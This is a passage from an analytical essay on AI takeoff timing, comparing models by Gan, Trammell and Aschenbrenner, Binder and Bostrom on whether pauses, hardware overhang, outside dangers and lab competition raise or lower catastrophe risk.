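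| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

So the reason to wait is substantial only if both are true, and even then the later pause is just 7% more effective than the immediate one. That is some evidence against a very high w, though a planned pause is different from a takeoff that happens to go slowly. The lab spends more than half its compute on safety during the pause, but would still be spending 5% in a slower takeoff without new rules.

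A lab could also pause and then restart with all the chips it has accumulated. In Gan's version of this, the pause begins after six weeks and leaves a risk of 20%, compared with 15% for an immediate pause followed by the original path. Some of that difference comes from starting the pause later, so the overhang adds at most about five percentage points to the risk. The pause as a whole still removes 55 points.

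A pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. The lab has more chips when it restarts, so it spends less time with each dangerous model on the way up. This reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201, while the wait adds only 0.028. The hardware overhang therefore lowers the risk in this version of the model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab then spends the year of the pause with a more dangerous AI.

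### If speed itself is dangerous

Most people who worry about overhang would reject that conclusion, because they think a fast takeoff is dangerous in itself. Gan's equation leaves this out by making each step equally dangerous at any speed.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) explains why the assumption matters by distinguishing state risk, which depends on the technology people already have, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. With state risk alone, faster progress can help but cannot hurt. If the world has to pass through a dangerous period, faster progress shortens it. If the danger never fades, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. The paper also argues that richer societies will pay more for safety, which is another reason to expect danger to fall as technology advances.

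Transition risk is different. If each new technology requires an experiment with a small chance of disaster, doing the same experiments earlier doesn't change the total chance, as in Gan's model. A more recent version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth does raise the total if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger per month. Even then, stopping altogether isn't the safest choice while some state risk exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the abstract of their 2025 revision that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

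Suppose chips accumulate as usual in Gan's scenario. Using Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research, we estimate that the 12-month halt raises the total risk only if doubling the speed of a step makes that step nearly seven times as dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the threshold falls to about 1.6 times. The case for avoiding an overhang is therefore strongest for people who think that safety research achieves little and that fast progress is especially risky.

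It may be tempting to use Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work as an argument for scaling early, since they mostly favour faster progress. But their result about state risk requires every relevant technology to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which the hazard at time t is:

hazard = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first factor is dangerous technology, which grows faster when k is higher. The second is protection, which improves independently of the technology. For k below 1, the cumulative hazard is 1 ÷ (1 − k). Raising k from 0.5 to 0.75 increases it from 2 to 4, and the chance of survival falls from about 14% to 2%. If k is above 1, a catastrophe is certain.

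Spending more on compute looks more like this example than like balanced progress, because it mainly speeds up AI capabilities. Some of the extra chips could go to safety research, but they won't make legislatures work any faster. Similarly, in Gan's model, a month of safety research at the usual share adds the same amount of knowledge however fast capabilities are growing.

### Dangers outside AI and gains for people alive today

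Gan's probabilities cover only loss of control during the takeoff, so they include no risk from waiting before it. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence not only gives people more time for alignment research, but also exposes them for longer to asteroids, other dangerous technologies and anything else that a safe superintelligence might prevent.

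Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) turns this into a rule for when to stop waiting. The best time to deploy is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a percentage equal to that year's risk of some other catastrophe. Suppose other dangers carry a 1% risk a year, and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 5%. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

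Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one. If the only options are to launch it now or never, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

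When safety improves during the wait, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is no more than a few years. If the initial risk is low, it is best to launch almost at once. The best delay is also shorter when safety work is very fast, because the job is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed.

His division of the delay into two periods, before and after AGI becomes technically possible, is the part most relevant to early scaling. Because he assumes the safety windfall, he often finds it best to reach AGI sooner than people otherwise would and then pause for some months or years before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is close to Altman's preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff, but it depends on developers deliberately waiting once they have AGI. Using up spare hardware beforehand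 doesn't give them a reason to wait. If competition makes the pause impossible, they have lost the earlier time and don't get the windfall.

Bostrom lists a hardware or algorithm overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He also says people might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and then refuse to pause when it would have helped. A halt today could therefore do more harm than the lost months alone.

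Bostrom and Gan use different units, but we can roughly compare their main quantities. A person with 40 years of life remaining has about a 0.2% chance of dying in an average month. In Gan's scenario, waiting a month at the start of takeoff raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe, in relative terms, by about 12% if the baseline risk is 75% and by about 2.4% if it is 25%. This gain equals the risk of dying during the wait when the baseline risk is about 2.4%. Above that, even people who care only about their own survival should want the extra month. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the break-even baseline risk is about 26%, and a self-interested person who expects a lower risk should prefer not to wait. These figures ignore any improvement in the quality of life, which would be a reason to hurry.

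Many readers disliked Bostrom's approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent at present. A LessWrong commenter complained that it assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would still quote it in favour of going faster. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows if existing people are one of the things that matter, not claiming that only they matter. He had planned a companion analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which would also count future generations, but set it aside to keep the paper from getting even longer.

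### Institutions and the lead

Months and probabilities of catastrophe both leave out how well society copes with sudden change. A takeoff could overwhelm courts, schools and employers without anyone losing control of AI. Bostrom suggests that systems close to AGI might also help people make biological weapons, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. Much of this presumably depends on the peak growth rate. In an earlier example, extra compute made takeoff a year longer but its final year much faster, which would look like an improvement if we counted only takeoff months.

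A common scale can also hide who is ahead. Ord points out that if progress is steady, a lab that is a year behind stays about a year behind, but if progress suddenly speeds up, the first lab to benefit could gain the equivalent of many years on its rivals. A smoother takeoff might therefore prevent one company or country from becoming far more powerful than everyone else, even if it did nothing to prevent loss of control. But this depends on how the developer smooths the takeoff, since a company that uses up the overhang by buying chips its rivals would have used may end up further ahead.

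Restraint has a similar problem, because the 12 months in the halt example are worth much less if a rival spends them racing. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower takes as long as 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because it gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and slows as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Some domestic rules that make the leading country's AI safer also raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up with very capable AI of its own.

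Gan's model of competing labs suggests that rivalry may affect the length of takeoff more than chip supply does. Three racing labs get through takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the world gets much less of the benefit. The exact numbers come from the same illustrative scenario, but the 51-month difference between racing and coordination is more than seven times the 6.8 months of takeoff that a lab gains by not halting.
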